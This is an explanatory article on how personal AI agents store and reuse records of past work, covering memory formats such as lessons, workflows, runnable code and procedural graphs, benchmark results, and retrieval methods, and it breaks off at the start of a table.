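# Recursive self-improvement in personal AI agents that learn from their past work

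## What changes when an agent keeps its past work

A personal agent is an AI system that works for one user across many sessions, with access to that user's files, messages and tools. Many such agents now keep a record of their work and use it in later tasks. If that works, the agent does a user's tenth tax summary better or more cheaply than the first, even though its language model hasn't changed. This counts as recursive self-improvement only if it also makes the agent better at improving, so that later gains are larger or come faster. Whether it does depends on which part of the agent is improving.

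### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next. Training sets the weights, and a model is called frozen when they then stay fixed, as they do in ordinary use. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the tokens that go into the model when it generates. A frozen model can use information about a particular user only if that information is in its context window.

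The harness is the software around the model. It controls what the model reads, which tools the model can call and what is saved. The harness first puts the user's request into the context window. The model then produces a step, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the harness carries it out and appends the result to the context window. This loop repeats until the task ends.

An agent that works for months does not run continuously. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a design in which the agent sleeps until an event arrives, such as a scheduled task. It then starts a session, works through the loop, writes down what happened and goes back to sleep. A session here starts with an empty context window, so the agent loses whatever it did not write down.

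An employee might use a model to write a weekly expense report for a finance department that wants hotel breakfasts on a separate line. General training wouldn't teach the model that rule, because it is specific to one company. A static model (here, a frozen model in a harness that saves nothing) would include breakfast in the room charge on the hundredth report just as it did on the first, because the employee's corrections are lost when each session closes. A much stronger static model would write a tidier report but would still have to ask how to list breakfast. An agent with memory can read what it saved from the previous ninety-nine reports, including the corrections, the layout that finance accepted, and the folder where the receipts usually are.

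### Memory and its neighbours

An agent's memory is everything it keeps between sessions. Some of it is history, which consists of past outputs and trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a single task, including the request, the steps, the tool results and the outcome. The rest is material the agent derives from its history, such as lessons, which are short texts meant to guide later tasks.

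Writing lessons involves a guess about the future, because an agent like Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next (Anthropic, *The components of agent memory*, 2026). In its account of that article, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience, including its dealings with users and the tasks they give it, and keeps from one session to the next. The definition leaves out three other things that people might call learning.

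Memory is different from weight changes, in-context learning and compaction. Training a model on expense reports would change its weights and produce a different model. In-context learning happens within a single conversation. If an employee explains the rule for breakfast expenses, the model follows it until the session ends, but the next session starts without it. Compaction happens when a long session outgrows the context window. The model summarizes the older turns and continues in a new window that begins with the summary. This is easy to mistake for memory because it produces a text for later reading, but the summary is used to finish the current task. It would become memory if the agent saved it where a later session could find it.

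*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal agents improve with use. It clears the context window between tasks so that any gain has to come through stored material. Xue, Ding and colleagues point out that other tests leave the earlier material in view, in a long context window or a growing chat history, and so don't separate memory from in-context learning.

Some critics think the word "memory" overstates what the technology does. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, describes the feature as selected summaries of earlier interactions that the application places next to the current prompt. Dobson argues that this only looks like lasting adaptation, since the underlying model is unchanged, and that it lets companies assemble detailed user profiles they can sell or mine. The description of the mechanism is accurate, but the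 employee uses the model and the harness together, and that combination does produce a different hundredth report. Whether this is learning seems to depend mostly on whether one counts the harness as part of the learner.

### What current systems keep

According to Anthropic's documentation, each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window, and two kinds of text carry knowledge between sessions. CLAUDE.md files contain instructions that the user writes, and auto memory contains notes that Claude writes. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads too. Anthropic says Claude's notes contain the user's preferences, corrections the user has made, and facts about the project that Claude could not work out from the code. Each code repository has its own notes, so notes from one project don't carry over to others.

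Claude Code keeps its memory in a folder. *Claude Code Memory, Explained*, a guide from MemoryPlugin, which sells a rival memory product, describes an index file called MEMORY.md and topic files such as debugging.md. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of every session, and Claude opens the topic files when it needs them. The folder stays on one computer and doesn't sync to others. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can instead use Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets them choose where and how to store the data.

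Hermes, from Nous Research, and the open-source OpenClaw are closer to the general-purpose personal agent in the expense example. According to Xue and colleagues, persistent workspaces, memories and skills are core parts of both systems. A skill is a stored procedure, written as instructions or runnable code, that the agent can open and follow. Agents like these can keep memory records, skills, profile entries, indexes of past sessions and saved files, all of which the PAST-Bench team switches on and off in its experiments. An agent can therefore hold both the raw history of a task and several things it has made from that history, and these may disagree with one another.

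### How a memory agent differs from a static model

| | Static model | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing, until the maker releases new weights | Text and code that the harness stores |
| How soon | At the next release | As early as the next session |
| Who pays, and for what | The maker, for training | The user or developer, for tokens to write, tidy and reread notes |
| Inspecting a change | Hard: weights are numbers, with no sentence to read | Easy where the notes are plain text |
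| Undoing a change | Return to an older model, with all its other differences | Edit or delete one note, or restore an older copy |

Keeping notes adds a small cost to every session. At about four characters to a token, 25 kilobytes of notes come to some 6,000 tokens, and Claude Code can load that much at the start of every session, whether or not the notes are relevant to the task. Tidying the notes uses more tokens. Anthropic's process for this, which it calls dreaming, reviews past sessions and reworks the stored notes between tasks; the general term is consolidation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic bills dreaming at its standard token prices. Memory therefore makes an agent cheaper overall only if the notes save more work than they cost to keep, and an agent that writes many notes about a task it will never repeat is more expensive than a static one.

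The clearest advantage is that users can inspect what the agent has kept. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that the user can open, edit or delete. Dreaming leaves the original memory intact, so a bad revision need not destroy the earlier version, and users can choose to review the changes before they take effect, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Users have no comparable way to inspect or edit a single fact in a model's weights.

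Still, users who read the notes know what the model will see but can't be sure what it will do. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both kinds of file as context, not as enforced settings. To rule out an action, a user has to use a hook, which is harness code that blocks the action whatever the model decides. Errors also take effect immediately. If the agent mistakenly writes down that finance wants breakfast included with the room, and the harness loads that note every time, every report from the next one on will be wrong, and deleting the note later won't correct the ones already sent.

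### A notation for improvement

Liu, Feng and colleagues supply a compact way to say which part of an agent is changing. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write version *k* of an agent as

$$A^{(k)} = (M^{(k)}, H^{(k)}; E^{(k)})$$

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness and *E* the environment, meaning the tasks and the setting in which the agent works. Memory and skills are part of *H*. The semicolon marks off the environment, which is outside the agent proper. Improvement is then a step from one version of some component to the next:

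$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

*X* is whatever is changing. Φ is the feedback, which may come from a person, from the environment (such as a failed test or a rejected form) or from another AI system acting as judge. *I* is the improver, the procedure that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.

In the expense case, *X* is the agent's memory and Φ is the email from finance rejecting the report. The improver is whatever turns that email into a stored rule. It might be an instruction in the harness, such as "after a correction, write down the general rule behind it", which the model carries out. *M* stays fixed.

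Liu and colleagues count revising a piece of work as improving the agent only if the revision changes something reusable. Keeping the revised version is not enough. For example, storing a corrected expense report in an archive that no later session opens does not improve the agent.

With this notation it is possible to separate three levels of ambition.

*Reusing saved work* means using something from an earlier task to help with a later one. For example, the agent might copy the layout of last week's report. A very crude improver that only saves every output is enough for this.

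*Improving over time* means that successive versions of the agent do better on new tasks because of what the memory holds. Reusing past work does not guarantee this, since the agent can copy an earlier mistake as easily as a useful layout. The natural measure is the persistence gap, which is the agent's score with memory from earlier tasks switched on minus its score with that memory switched off. The improver can stay the same throughout.

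*Improving the improver* means that *I* itself becomes the thing that changes:

$$I^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}(I^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

Suppose the expense agent finds that its notes on rejected reports never help because they record the amount finance rejected but not the rule behind the rejection. It rewrites its instructions for taking notes. If it then needs one rejection to learn a rule instead of four, its improver has improved, and this is the level that should be called recursive self-improvement. If it learns no faster, the agent has changed its improver without improving it.

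A rising score does not show which of these last two levels an agent has reached. An agent with a fixed note-taking routine may improve every month for a year without getting any better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues make this point, as does Wen (2026) in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which does not count repeated optimisation alone as recursive self-improvement. Wen finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but finds no demonstration of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

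Xue and colleagues use the term "online self-evolution" for a personal agent that changes its later behaviour by reusing earlier experience, without retraining. This corresponds to improving over time, which they call a foundation for recursive self-improvement, not the full form of it. They argue that before an agent can work on its own learning, it must complete a more basic loop of identifying useful experience, preserving it after the session ends, retrieving it at the right moment, applying it correctly, and revising it when it goes out of date. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and in their experiments memory improved results unevenly.

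"Recursive self-improvement" also commonly refers to AI systems that help build their successors by writing training code or running experiments for the next model. Wen treats this automated research in the same framework as memory and skills, and the logic is similar, but it aims to produce a new *M*, which the developer can then release to everyone. A personal agent with a frozen model instead changes *H* for one user, so an expense agent could reach the recursive level without affecting the next generation of models.

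### The limit that a frozen model sets

Memory supplies information and procedures, but the model still has to notice, understand and apply them. Liu and colleagues distinguish between producing a harness update and benefiting from it, because the benefit depends on whether the model can activate and follow what the update contains.

An Anthropic experiment, described by 机器之心, shows how much this varies between models. The task came from Continual Learning Bench, which tests how well agents use memory over long tasks. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, it saw the correct answer and could write a note to help with later ones. Each question started a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over.

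The models all had the same kind of folder available but differed in how well they could use it. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had verified. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing the hypothesis and storing the result as a rule, usually with a note on how it had verified the rule.

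The older model, Sonnet 4.6, struggled partly because it read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. When Anthropic added an instruction to read the notes first and test each hypothesis explicitly, Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled. So a low score with memory on does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because a better harness can fix some of the problem.

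A smaller persistence gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent, because a model that already does well without memory has less to gain from notes. In the same experiment, the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about as well as Opus 5 with memory but slightly higher without it, so their gaps were a little smaller.

Other limits remain even with better instructions. A stored procedure for reconciling forty receipts in three currencies helps little if the model loses track at the twelfth receipt. Runnable code helps because it does the arithmetic instead of the model, but a model or person must first write the code correctly, and the agent must recognise when to run it. The improver is also limited by the ability of the model it uses. In the database experiment, the same model answered the questions and wrote the notes, so a model that could not tell a tested rule from a guess filled its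 own memory with guesses.

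## Turning records of past work into reusable lessons

The raw record of a task is usually too long to reread every time and too full of one-off details to copy. Many agents therefore have a language model, often the same one that did the task, read the record afterward and write a shorter version for later sessions. This version can take several forms, each of which suits some later tasks better than others.

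### One trajectory in five forms

Suppose the user of the expense agent comes back from Lyon and asks for a report on the trip. With most of the detail cut, the raw record might look like this:

```
task   write and submit the report for Lyon, 12-14 October
1      list_files("Receipts/October")   9 files
2      read("hotel_lyon.pdf")           412.00 EUR, of which breakfast 36.00
3      fill("Accommodation", 412.00)
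4      submit()                         REJECTED: meals need their own line
5      fill("Accommodation", 376.00)
6      fill("Meals", 36.00)
7      submit()                         ACCEPTED
```

The full version would also contain the text of the invoice and every screen of the finance portal, perhaps several thousand tokens. Its main advantage is that nobody had to decide in advance what mattered. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's work on memory, treats raw transcripts as evidence an agent can return to when a note is wrong. Some systems keep only the raw record. According to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), Memento stores raw trajectories and leaves the model to interpret them when it rereads them.

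A worked example is the same record with the mistake removed, leaving the request, the invoice, the two amounts and the acceptance. Models imitate such patterns well, but the example no longer shows why the agent split the bill.

A written lesson gives the reason and drops the steps:

> Finance rejects a hotel total that includes breakfast. Check the hotel invoice for meals and enter them on the Meals line.

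A workflow keeps the order of the steps and puts named blanks where the details of this trip were:

> Enter a hotel invoice
> 1. Open {hotel_invoice} and find {total} and {meals}.
> 2. Enter {total} minus {meals} under Accommodation.
> 3. Enter {meals} under Meals.
> 4. Submit, and check that the portal shows ACCEPTED.

Runnable code goes further and does part of the work itself:

```python
def hotel_lines(total, meals):
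    return {"Accommodation": total - meals, "Meals": meals}
```

The function subtracts correctly every time, and a model can call it after reading only its name and a one-line description. But nothing in the function shows that the split came from a finance department rule. If the department changes that rule, the function will keep returning the old split.

The token counts below are rough estimates for this invented case.

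| Form | What it keeps | What it loses | Tokens to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Everything, including the error and its cause | Nothing, but the useful part is hard to find | Several thousand |
| Worked example | A concrete case that succeeded | The failed attempt and the reason for the fix | A few hundred |
| Written lesson | The rule and the reason for it | The exact steps and fields | About 30 |
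| Workflow | The order of the steps | The particular case, and often the reason | About 80 |
| Runnable code | An exact, repeatable operation | The reason, and any flexibility | About 30, or fewer if the model reads only the description |

An agent can use more than one of these. It could load the lesson at the start of each session, call the function when it processes a hotel invoice, and keep the raw record in an archive.

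### The first systems

Several of these forms go back to 2023. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent wrote a short critique of its failed attempt and read it before retrying the task. The critique helped with the retry but wasn't meant for other tasks. *ExpeL*, by Zhao and colleagues, produced lessons for new tasks. Its agent first collected successful and failed attempts on a set of training tasks. A model then built a list of general insights by comparing a failure with a success on the same task and by examining groups of successes together. It could add an insight, edit one, or vote one up or down as more evidence came in. On new tasks, the agent read the list together with a few similar past successes.

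*Voyager*, also from 2023, stored code. Its agent played Minecraft by writing small programs, running them, and revising them in response to error messages and changes in the game. When the model's check indicated that a program had worked, the agent saved it in a library under a description of what it did. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a program for making a tool could reuse one for collecting wood.

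A simpler approach is to save successful runs as worked examples, without writing lessons from them. Sarukkai and colleagues (2025) had an agent build a database of its own successful trajectories and retrieve similar ones as examples for each new task. Success rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 75% to 79% on a set of database-query tasks. This is a useful baseline for the methods below, because any method that uses a model to write lessons ought to do better than saving successful runs.

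### Agent Workflow Memory

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, worked on agents that use websites. They define an experience *e* as an instruction *q* together with the trajectory of steps the agent took to carry it out. An induction module *I*, which is a language model with a fixed prompt, turns a set of experiences into a set of workflows, and the harness adds these to the agent's memory *M*:

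$$I(\mathcal{E}) \to \mathcal{W}, \qquad M + \mathcal{W} \to M_w$$

The extracting model receives a list of tasks, each with its instruction and the actions that solved it. A short prompt tells the model to find sequences of actions that recur across tasks and write each one as a workflow of at least two steps. Workflows should not overlap, and descriptive variable names should replace anything that changes from task to task. For example, an instruction to buy dry cat food on Amazon should yield a workflow for searching for {product-name}, because future tasks are more likely to involve searching for some product than searching for cat food.

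The model outputs workflows as text separated by blank lines, and the harness splits the text at those lines and stores each workflow separately. A saved workflow has a description of its purpose followed by steps. Each step contains a sentence about the state of the page, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action as a line of code, such as a click on a button.

If good examples already exist, the agent can extract all its workflows before it starts work. Otherwise it learns as it goes. It attempts a task, another model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and if so the extracting model writes workflows from it, which go into memory before the next task:

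$$M^{t} + \{w^{t}\} \to M^{t+1}$$

The Lyon report would pass this check because finance eventually accepted it. If the user had given up after the rejection, the agent would have saved nothing.

Every workflow for a given website goes into the context window, so the agent never has to search for the right one. This is practical because there are few workflows per website, about seven by Wang and colleagues' count. The agent used workflows in 94% of the test tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites.

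New workflows can also build on old ones. On a map site, the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name. When a later task required a zip code, the agent followed that workflow to find the place and then added steps for reading off the code. The longer sequence became a new workflow. Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect, although most of the improvement on that site came within about the first 40 tasks, after which the success rate levelled off. The agent improved over time by accumulating better workflows, but this was not recursive self-improvement because its procedure for extracting them stayed the same.

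The method, using GPT-4, completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written guidance for the sites. Many WebArena tasks are variants of one template, so a saved workflow can easily help. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a subset with only one task from each template. The agent completed 33.2% of these, compared with 20.5% for a similar agent without workflows.

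### How much the form matters

Wang and colleagues also varied the form of the saved material, which sometimes made surprisingly little difference. In one variant, a simple program replaced the model that extracted workflows. It removed duplicate runs and invalid clicks and saved the rest as complete examples, with all their specific details. On WebArena, this scored 35.6%, compared with 35.5% for abstract workflows. On Mind2Web, a benchmark with more varied websites, abstract workflows did better, with 45.1% of individual steps correct compared with 43.4% for complete examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that complete examples bias the agent towards page elements that resemble those in the example. This is consistent with the results on both benchmarks, since copying details is less of a problem when the next task is on the same site.

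Writing the actions in plain English instead of code made little difference either. The share of correct steps rose from 45.1% to 45.4%, while the share of whole tasks completed fell from 4.8% to 3.6%.

They then turned each workflow into a function that the agent could call as a single action. The agent called these functions in only 18.5% of tasks, and the share of correct steps rose by 1.3 points. One reason for the small gain is that a function runs a fixed sequence of clicks even if the page changes partway through. When someone types "New York" into a flight-booking form, for example, the site may open a list of nearby airports, and the function has no step for choosing one. An agent that reads the workflow as text can stop and choose. Code is therefore a good way to store the arithmetic in the Lyon report, but it is riskier for the clicks in the finance portal.

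### Learning from failures with ReasoningBank

Agent Workflow Memory learns only from runs that the judge counts as successful. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* criticises it for being unable to learn from failures, recoveries from mistakes, or runs that succeeded inefficiently. The Lyon report contains a recovery. A workflow that keeps only the final steps would get the split right, but it would omit the rejection message, which is the only evidence of why the split matters.

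ReasoningBank (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) saves general insights and pieces of reasoning that could help with similar tasks, without the fixed step-by-step structure of a workflow, according to *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026). After each task, the extracting model receives the trajectory and a judgement of whether it succeeded, and it writes items from both successes and failures. Each item has a title, a short description and the advice itself. When a new task arrives, a retriever selects the most relevant items, and only those go into the context window.

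| | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Successful runs | Successful and failed runs |
| Saves | Ordered steps with blanks | Short pieces of general advice |
| Next session reads | All workflows for the site | The items the retriever selects |
| From the Lyon report | How to enter a hotel invoice | Look for bundled charges before submitting a total |

In the original tests, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. When Ye and colleagues retested both methods with a stronger agent, the gains were small and inconsistent.

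They also read the saved items and found that the extracting model lacked information about the agent's limits. Nobody had told it that the agent could only use a web browser, so it repeatedly saved advice to use a site's API, an interface for programs. That advice is sensible in general, but this agent had no way to call an API. A trajectory of the agent's actions often doesn't show what the agent was unable to do, so the harness has to supply that information separately.

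### Procedural graphs

Workflows and lessons are separate pieces of text, so an agent may retrieve one without retrieving the others that one depends on. If the expense agent retrieves its advice about submitting a report but not its advice about checking the invoice first, it may submit the wrong total.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, connect the pieces. Their graph has a node for each kind of action, reasoning step or task status, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the second may follow the first. Each arrow has three short texts attached. For the Lyon report, the arrow from "read invoice" to "enter accommodation" might have these:

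- condition: the invoice includes meals
- guidance: subtract the meals and enter them on their own line
- pitfalls: do not enter the invoice total as accommodation

During a task, the harness matches the agent's latest action to a node and takes the part of the graph the agent could reach in the next two steps. A language model reads that part along with the last three steps of the trajectory and writes advice for the current step, which the harness adds to the agent's prompt. The agent can ignore the advice, so it can still deal with an unexpected list of airports. Generating the advice requires an extra model call at each step.

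The graph changes between batches of tasks. A refining model compares high-scoring and low-scoring trajectories and proposes nodes and arrows to add or delete. The harness then tries the edited graph, *G′*, on a separate set of validation tasks. It replaces the current graph, *G*, only if the average score *S* is at least as high as before:

$$S(G') \ge S(G)$$

The refining model also receives the edits that failed this test, so that it doesn't keep proposing them. Agent Workflow Memory judges whether a task succeeded but doesn't test whether the resulting workflow helps with another one. Such a test is a real advantage, but it requires a stock of tasks with known scores, which most users don't have outside a benchmark. An employee with fifty accepted expense reports could perhaps supply something close.

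Lu and colleagues gave several methods the same training trajectories and the same basic agent, so their study is one of the few direct comparisons between forms of memory. In the table below, RAP retrieves past trajectories to use as worked examples. GDPval consists of professional tasks that graders score against an expert's criteria, and τ-bench tests whether an agent follows a company's policy while dealing with a user.

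| Form of memory | GDPval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 72.2 | 86.6 |
| Worked examples (RAP) | 71.4 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Written insights (ExpeL) | 64.7 | 64.4 | 91.8 |
| Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 63.9 | 67.8 | 67.2 |
| Procedural graph | 78.8 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

The graph came first or tied for first in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Its wins in the two Gemini columns were among its largest, and its margins elsewhere were often much smaller. The scores are also quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of 45 to 68 for the score of 56.4 without memory.

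The older methods are arguably more informative, because none of them helped in every case. Workflows lowered Sonnet 4.6's score on simulated household tasks by 19 points but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same benchmark from 94.8 to 99.3. Worked examples helped a lot with professional documents but hurt on the household tasks. The best form of lesson seems to depend on the model and the task, so a personal agent that handles expenses, email and travel may well need more than one.

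### Saving as a prediction

Before deciding how to store a lesson, an agent has to decide what to save. 机器之心, following Anthropic, describes this choice as a kind of prediction. When an agent writes down a rule, it predicts that the same pattern will come up again. When it records a checked fact, it predicts that a later session will need the fact and use it without rechecking.

A simple inequality shows what the agent has to guess. Saving a note is worthwhile if

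$$n \cdot b > w + m \cdot r$$

where *n* is the number of later tasks that the note helps with, *b* is the average benefit each time, *w* is the cost of writing it, *m* is the number of times a model reads it and *r* is the cost of each reading. The agent can estimate *w* and *r* when it writes the note, but *n* depends entirely on the future. The Lyon hotel's address probably has an *n* of zero. The rule about breakfast has an *n* of perhaps forty a year for someone who travels a lot, until finance changes the form.

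In an Anthropic experiment, two Claude models playing the video game *Pokémon Red* differed greatly in how much they saved to memory. The game takes many thousands of steps, and badges give a simple count of a player's progress. Each model began with a memory folder it could read and edit. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the older model, saved almost everything, with a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. After about 10,000 steps, it had 413 files in 225 folders and one badge. At the same point, Claude Fable 5 had 10 files and four badges. The older model's notes came to about 978,000 characters and the newer one's to about 43,400, according to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026).

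At four characters per token, that is roughly 245,000 tokens compared with 11,000. Much of the larger set of notes also went out of date as the game progressed. Sonnet 3.7 spent more and more of its effort on the notes. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

Fable 5 left out of its notes anything the screen would show, such as its position and its money. It kept goals, routes, plans for difficult battles and rules it had worked out, because it would lose those if it didn't write them down. Some of the rules had weak evidence behind them. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, an easy target, it changed the timing of its button presses, caught the creature on the next try and recorded the change as a method, though that one success could easily have been luck.

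Fable 5 is a much more capable model in general and would probably have played better even without notes, so the comparison doesn't show that better notes led to the three extra badges. Separating the two effects would require giving both sets of notes to the same model.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer because it changed the instructions and kept the model the same. On the database questions from Continual Learning Bench, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures. Both lost most of the benefit of having a memory, presumably because the rule kept them from saving confirmed facts that they needed for the next question. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only a light instruction to save a note when a user asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to the model.

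### Do self-written skills help?

The evidence on whether agents can write good skills for themselves is mixed. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 86 tasks from 11 fields with no skills, with skills prepared by people, and with skills the agents wrote themselves. The human-prepared skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, although they lowered it on some tasks. The self-written skills gave no benefit on average.

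In this test, the agent wrote its skills before attempting the task, so it had no trajectory to learn from and could only write down what the model already knew. The breakfast rule would never appear in such a skill, because no model could guess it. *SkillsBench* is therefore good evidence that models gain little from writing themselves general advice, but weak evidence about skills that come from experience.

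Agents do better in comparisons where they can draw on experience. On WebArena, an agent using workflows extracted by Agent Workflow Memory scored 35.5%, against 33.0% for SteP, an agent with 14 workflows that human experts wrote for those websites. SteP was still ahead on three of the five sites, by a clear margin on shopping and Reddit. The two agents also differ in more than their workflows, so the gap doesn't only reflect the quality of the workflows. Lu and colleagues report that their graphs, starting from a minimal skeleton, matched or beat graphs that people had designed, and that the same process could repair a flawed expert design. Their agent had both a record of real attempts and a test that rejected bad edits.

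But experience alone may not be enough. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which small grid puzzles disappear for a while and then return with new inputs, so an agent can reuse its old method but not its old answer. Each wrong answer or request for a demonstration uses one unit from a budget of sixteen, and failing to solve a puzzle uses all sixteen. Three agent harnesses, including Hermes and OpenClaw, ran the test with the model GPT-6 Luna and their ordinary memory features.

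Hermes loaded its saved skills nearly all of the 175 times a puzzle returned. They made almost no difference, because they contained general advice about solving puzzles. The 46 times Hermes retrieved something that named the specific puzzle, it solved 52%, compared with 81% the other 129 times. The notes may have caused some of that gap, but the agent may also have written more notes about the puzzles it found hard.

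When the experimenters told the same harnesses to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the part of the budget that learning could save. This need not contradict Anthropic's advice to leave the choice to the model, because the people who wrote the puzzle instruction knew that every puzzle would come back in a form that a program could solve. The rule to record only failures rested on a worse guess about which notes the next question would require. A user who knows that the expense report is due every Friday can help a personal agent in the same way by telling it so.

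## Finding the right piece of past work

Agent Workflow Memory can load everything it has saved for a website, but a personal agent's history soon grows too large for that. Two thousand past tasks at 5,000 tokens each come to ten million tokens, far more than a model can usefully read before a task such as writing an expense report. The harness or the model has to pick out a few items, and using the wrong ones can give worse results than using none.

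### From a request to a ranked list

Suppose the user of the expense agent writes, "Do the Berlin trip, please." The simplest harness searches with that sentence, which is a poor query because it doesn't mention expenses, hotels or meals. A harness may therefore have a model rewrite it first, perhaps as "expense report, business trip, hotel invoice". Developers can also prepare the stored items for search. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, a model removes names and other specifics from task descriptions before storage, which makes it easier for a lesson from a trip to Lyon to match a request about Berlin.

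An embedding model then turns the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or more. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness has already computed a vector for each stored item, so it only has to compare them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\| \, \|d\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts are mostly unrelated.

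If each vector had only two numbers, the Berlin query might be (0.8, 0.6) and the lesson about hotel breakfasts (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A note about the receipts folder at (1, 0) scores 0.80, and a note about a colleague's birthday at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The harness puts the text of the few highest-scoring items into the context window.

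Embeddings are bad at matching exact strings. For example, invoice numbers 20471 and 20417 have almost the same embedding. Keyword search can tell them apart because it looks for the literal characters, but it would miss a note about "meals" if the query said "breakfast".

The harness can filter by date when a user asks for last October's report, and favour newer notes when the finance department has changed its form. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) reports that Generative Agents, a 2023 system of simulated characters, ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance.

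Links help when no single item holds the whole answer. The breakfast lesson could link to the Lyon record, which has the rejection message, and to a note on the finance form. Anthropic used Opus 5 to test a linked wiki on 25 questions about company documents. According to PyTorchKR, the wiki plus search met 61% of the grading criteria, compared with 53% for search alone. On questions about mergers that required facts from several documents, the figures were 87% and 73%, according to *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026). The wiki had no clear advantage on a task where one document usually contained the answer, and building and maintaining it took extra computation.

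### Combining the rankings

A harness that runs both a similarity search and a keyword search gets two lists with scores on different scales. A cosine of 0.96 and a keyword score of 14 can't sensibly be added. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each item's position in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

Suppose the breakfast lesson comes 2nd in both lists, while an old Berlin itinerary comes 1st for keywords and 4th for similarity.

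- Breakfast lesson: 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323
- Berlin itinerary: 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320

The lesson wins narrowly because the constant 60 shrinks the advantage of first place; without it, the itinerary would win by 1.25 to 1. An item that does fairly well in both lists now tends to beat one that does very well in only one. The drawback is that the method ignores how closely each item matches, so a near-perfect match and a barely adequate one count the same if both come first.

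*Agent memory on Elasticsearch* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a memory system that combines searches this way and then applies a reranker, a model that reorders the best candidates. On 168 questions, the system reached a recall of 0.89 in the top ten results. Recall measures whether the search found the relevant memories, which is easier to test than whether they helped with the task.

### Similar tasks can need different methods

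Suppose the expense agent has also written a report for a trip to Geneva. A client paid for that trip and wanted the whole hotel bill on a single line. The Geneva and Berlin requests look almost identical, so Geneva may well come first in a similarity search, and an agent that follows it will get the Berlin report rejected. A similarity search can also miss useful work. A conference fee that includes lunch needs the same treatment as a hotel bill that includes breakfast, but the two requests share few words.

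The choice of past cases matters more because agents often follow them closely, as Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied three agents: one that wrote code to query health records, one that planned driving routes and one that classified network attacks. Each retrieved between one and four past cases to use as examples. The more similar the retrieved requests were to the current one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

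The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A second experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers retrieved the same cases but replaced the agent's own past routes with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the content of the retrieved cases affected what the agent did.

Following past cases helps when those cases are good. The table gives each agent's success rate under three policies for adding cases to memory. The last policy simulates a human check by comparing each output with the correct answer.

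| Agent | Starting cases only | Adds every case | Adds only checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
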